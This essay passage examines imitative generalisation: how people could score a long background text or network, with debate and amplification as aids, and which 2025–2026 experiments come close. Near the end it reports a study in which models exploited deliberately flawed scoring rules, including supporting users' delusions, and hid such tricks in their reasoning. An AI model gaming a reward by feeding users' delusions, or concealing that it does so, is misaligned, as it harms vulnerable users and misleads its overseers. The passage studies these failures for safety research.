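Ngo also asked why one couldn't just reward a machine for correct predictions and penalise explanations that sound suspicious. Barnes replied that nothing would make those explanations match the machine's actual reasoning. In imitative generalisation, people have to make predictions from *Z*, so a text that sounds sensible but doesn't help them predict gets a poor score for fit.

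An engineer also can't expect people to state that one instruction has a plausibility of −40 bits and another −10. Barnes suggests showing them two texts and asking which is more plausible. This gives the order but doesn't measure large differences well. If people preferred the description of the dog in all 1,000 comparisons, the engineer could conclude only that the odds were probably above about 300 to 1, or 8 bits. The true difference is 30 bits, but the rule about white pixels fits the data better by 10 bits, so an estimate of 8 bits would be too low to overcome its advantage.

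The engineer could measure a large difference between two texts by adding up the smaller differences along a series of texts between them. But the result would depend on how consistently people choose, which is part of why Anna's prior was impossible to distinguish from Ben's. So with this proposal the engineer doesn't have to extract the whole prior, but still has to put people's judgments on the same scale as the data.

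### Scoring a text too long to read

People who had read only a few pages of background could not match a machine that had learned from billions of entries. Christiano admits that forecasts based on a short *Z* would be worse than those of a person who had practised on the record for years. The proposal therefore allows a much larger *Z*, such as a library, and has AI systems help people read it. One form of help is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Another is amplification, in which AI assistants break a question into parts small enough for a person to handle.

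Predicting from a large *Z* seems manageable, because only a small part of it matters for any one question. Becker-Kahn compares it to answering a question after a few hours with Wikipedia. Judging the plausibility of the whole of *Z* seems much harder. Suppose *Z* consists of 1,000 statements that each have a probability of 99%. The chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000 if they are independent, but 99% if they are either all true or all false. A person would have to know how the statements depend on one another, but could only look at a few at a time.

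Geoffrey Irving, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, explains in *Learning the smooth prior* (written in 2021, made public in 2022) why the statements can't just be sorted into independent groups. He assumes that *Z* would be a network that produces statements on request. It could produce four versions of the claim that huskies are large, fluffy and wolf-like, each with a probability of 0.9. Since they mean almost the same thing, the probability that all four are true is also about 0.9, whereas multiplying the four probabilities would give 0.66. Adding the unrelated statement that tomatoes are usually red, also at 0.9, lowers the joint probability to about 0.8. But the network could also produce a long series of statements that changes gradually from huskies to tomatoes. Each statement depends strongly on its neighbours, and there is no clear point at which one subject ends and the other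 begins.

Irving hoped that people could judge small sets of statements and that a machine could work out the probability of the whole from those judgments. Becker-Kahn uses a four-sided die to show that judging pairs is not always enough. The statements "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4" each have probability 1/2. Any two are both true with probability 1/4, and all three are true with probability 1/4 as well. If the last statement is changed to "the roll is 2 or 3", the probabilities for single statements and pairs stay the same, but the three can no longer all be true. Someone who looked only at pairs could not tell a reasonable *Z* from one that contradicts itself. Similar examples exist for larger sets.

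Shah suggested using debate. One AI might put the probability of the whole text at 10⁻³⁰, with 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. Its opponent might agree about the first half but put the second at 10⁻¹¹, for a total of 10⁻²⁴. They would then divide the second half in the same way, and continue until they disagreed about a single sentence, which a person could judge. Irving replied that this seems to assume what it needs to show, because the person would have to judge that sentence in light of everything else in *Z*, which is feasible only if no more than one or two other statements matter.

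Shah also worried that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find misleading arguments wherever the assumption about small sets failed. Irving thought a large enough safety margin might prevent this. Rounding errors in a well-designed computer calculation have a known limit, and no AI, however intelligent, can find an input that exceeds it. But nobody has worked out a comparable limit for judgments of plausibility, and Irving was not sure that the scheme would work.

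Scoring the whole text, if someone found a way to do it, would help catch contradictions. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen and assumes for the sake of argument that it is correct. In the example, government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. An AI that answered questions about the two policies in separate conversations could support both. A *Z* that supported both would contain a contradiction, so it should get a very low plausibility score.

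### If *Z* has to resemble a neural network

Text may be the wrong form for *Z*, however long it is. Barnes points out that a written account of everything a vision model has learned about images would be extremely long, and that it is unclear how to write instructions that would help a person understand protein folding. *Z* could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. Even a blind person could use such a *Z* to label photographs, by checking whether the detectors for fluffy coats, pointed ears and tails were active. With text alone, that person would have to work through the image pixel by pixel.

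People would then judge whether the notes make sense. Suppose a note claims that one part of the network detects huskies, but the snow detector can activate that part without the detectors for ears, tail or coat. People could reject this *Z* as implausible, just as they would reject the written rule about white pixels.

Christiano originally imagined a *Z* much larger than a neural network, which another model would present to people in pieces. About a year later, he thought instead that *Z* would have to reflect the structure of the network that ordinary training produces. Because its weights already condense the data, he expected *Z* to be roughly the same size as the weights. Irving also thought it likely that *Z* would end up being the weights. Reading a billion weights at one per second would take almost 32 years.

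Under those conditions, the proposal depends on researchers' ability to understand neural networks. Barnes notes the proposal's similarity to Microscope AI, a plan in which researchers train a network, study what it has learned, and let people use that knowledge without running the network on the task. Becker-Kahn suggests that imitative generalisation may turn into a version of that plan. People's prior would still help reject implausible explanations of what a network does, but researchers would first have to produce those explanations. Irving commented that the scoring problem would remain even then, because some of what a network has learned is statistical, and people could understand it only by making some simplifying assumption.

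The search may also take too much work. Ordinary training can calculate how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, but no such calculation exists for replacing one word with another. Barnes and Christiano suggest that people could propose texts or edits to them, and that a model could learn to do the same. As the search moves to new kinds of text, people have to judge more examples and the imitating networks need further training, since what they learned from early candidates may not apply. Christiano wanted the process to be nearly as easy as training a network on the record directly, and acknowledged that it looked harder.

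In a 2021 podcast interview that Becker-Kahn quotes, Barnes said that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work, although completely impractical versions would do roughly the right thing. Becker-Kahn was undecided whether to continue or to work on understanding networks directly.

### Nearby experiments from 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, no experiment appears to have tested the full procedure, and Christiano does not seem to have published a revised version. Few people work on anything similar. *Human inductive biases*, an undated entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that about four full-time researchers work on such biases.

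The closest experiment is probably in Biddulph and Carroll (2026), *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*. A commenter saw big similarities between their work and imitative generalisation, and knew of no empirical studies of imitative generalisation. Biddulph and Carroll searched for written instructions that improve a language model's score on a task without changing its weights. One model attempts the task, and another reads the attempts and scores and rewrites the instructions. The procedure repeats these steps and keeps the best instructions.

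They deliberately used flawed scoring rules to see whether the instructions would reveal how the model exploited them. One rule rewarded the model for supporting users' delusions, but only if those users had trusted AI uncritically in the past. When the instructions led a model to exploit a rule often, they usually described the trick in plain English. Models that learned the same tricks through ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, mentioned them less consistently in their written reasoning. Deleting the descriptions from the instructions made the models exploit the rules less and do better at the real task.

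These results support the idea that a search can put what it learns into readable text, although in two of the three tasks no instructions scored as high as reinforcement learning did. Some texts also influenced the model in ways that were easy to miss. In one case, the remaining advice to use jargon such as "quantum" and "surveillance" still tended to make the model support delusions, even after the open description of the trick was gone. A person who judged such a text only by how plausible it sounded might approve it.

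In the experiment, however, a language model followed the instructions, and the search did not use people's judgments of plausibility as a prior. In Christiano's formula, this corresponds to maximising fit alone.

Other researchers have added a prior taken from a language model. In *Large Language Bayes* (2025), a language model reads an informal description of a problem and writes many candidate statistical models for it. The method then averages over the candidates, weighting each by how well it accounts for the data. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses a language model's perplexity as a prior over instructions. Penalising improbable wording keeps the search close to natural language and helps the instructions work on new cases when data are scarce.

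Natural wording is a poor substitute for plausibility, though. A language model may assign a higher probability to a fluent sentence about Thor causing lightning than to a correct but technical one about electric charge. Ellis used people's judgments to correct the same weakness in the wudsy task, but only for short descriptions of simple concepts. Nobody seems to have tried this with background texts as long as those Christiano had in mind.
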